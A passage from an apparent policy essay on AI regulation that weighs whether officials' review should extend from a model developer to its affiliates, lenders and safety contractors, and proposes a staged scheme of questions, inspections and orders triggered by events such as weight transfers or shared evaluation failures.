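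A defender of narrow reach could answer that the law should require anyone who holds a dangerous model's weights to guard them. Labs would then gain nothing by sending a copy to Ventures. This is a good answer, but it replaces the narrow boundary with a functional one for the most important asset. It also would not cover the manager's experiment if Ventures used the model through Labs' servers without receiving a copy. It is unclear how often companies would use affiliates in these ways to avoid review, because there has been so little official review to avoid.

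Reviewers who look only at the developer may also not learn that it depends on another company until that company has failed. The public learned of Irregular's role in four laboratories' testing because its test went wrong, and BCCI's regulators had a similar experience on a larger scale. The terms of Compute's bank loan could have become known in the same way.

Wide reach does not always prevent such surprises, since AIG's supervisor could see the whole group and still acted too late. A developer can also report many of its dependencies itself. If Labs had to name every company that stores its weights or tests its models, officials would know about the cloud company and the evaluator without reviewing either. They would mainly miss what Labs does not know, such as the names of the evaluator's other customers, and a right to ask questions would let them find that out.

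### Reach that can widen

One compromise gives officials a right to information from the whole group but leaves the safety duties with the developer. Officials could ask Compute about its loan and Ventures about its servers. If they found a problem, they would order Labs to fix it, perhaps by withdrawing its weights. This is much less intrusive than regulating every affiliate and keeps responsibility in one place.

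A right that covers only the group would still leave out Irregular and the cloud company, so it should extend to any company that does listed safety work for the developer. Labs can end a contract with Irregular, but it cannot make Parent give up a loan or force Compute to repair a server, and it may have nowhere else to train. A few duties would therefore have to bind the other companies directly. They should answer questions truthfully, guard any weights they hold, and not prevent the developer from obeying an order.

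Review could also **widen with size**. Mehta proposes a special tier for the most important laboratories and would ask very little of small projects. This saves staff and spares start-ups, but the law must specify which company's size counts. Irregular was testing some of the most capable models in the world, yet CNBC reported its valuation as $450 million, a tiny fraction of what its customers are worth. A threshold based on the contractor's own size would almost certainly have excluded it, so the size of the developer it serves is a better measure.

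Size rules can also change with politics. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place large non-bank groups under Federal Reserve supervision, tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed reversing part of that in 2026, as Mehta notes. A developer near a size threshold could spend more effort lobbying over it than meeting the requirements.

Review could instead **widen after a finding**. Officials would start with the developer and move to another company only when a finding pointed to it. Mehta's scheme is similar in that ordinary measurements set the usual requirements, but tighter controls apply at once when a model crosses a declared danger threshold. He would also have officials look for problems that appear at two or more laboratories within the same reporting period, and he lists shared evaluation suites among the links to watch. Under such a rule, OpenAI's disclosure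 in early August, days after Anthropic's, would have been enough for officials to question Irregular. They could have learned about Google some six weeks before the public did.

This approach rewards companies for not finding anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about laws that would apply only to models with dangerous properties, which would give developers a reason not to investigate those properties. If a frank report by Labs' safety team gave officials access to Parent's records, Parent would prefer a less frank report. Some of the triggers should therefore be events that a company cannot easily avoid recording, such as a sale of shares or a transfer of weights. A missing report should also be a trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers regularly disclose whether they have found dangerous new behaviour and what tests they used to look for it, which would at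 least show when a developer had not looked.

These approaches can be combined. No statute contains the following scheme, which is one way of doing it for developers above a size threshold.

| Stage | What opens it | Who answers | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The developer's size | The developer | Read its map of owners, affiliates and safety contractors, and the main contracts |
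| Questions | A transfer of weights, a change of control, or similar failures at two developers | Any affiliate or safety contractor with relevant facts | Require written answers within 14 days |
| Inspection | A serious incident, or an answer that is missing or contradicts the records | The company that does the work in question | Inspect that work and nothing else |
| Order | Evidence of a serious danger | The developer, or another company if the developer cannot fix the problem | Require a repair or the return of weights, subject to appeal |

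Each stage after the first would end when the company had resolved the problem, so that a brief lapse did not leave a contractor under permanent supervision. Officials would have questioned Ventures in March, when Labs gave it the unreleased model, and inspected it only if its answers were poor. The cloud company would normally appear only on the map. A hotel chain owned by Parent would appear there too, and officials would have no reason to contact it unless Parent had promised Labs money that depended on the hotels' profits, in which case they would ask only about that money.

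The scheme's 14 days would be too long in an emergency, such as someone copying model weights. Officials would need a way to go straight to an inspection or an order, with a court reviewing the decision afterwards. They would also have to accept that some failures will start in companies they had no reason to examine. Irregular's failure would probably have been one of these, unless someone had thought to check the internet connection during a routine review of how developers test their models.
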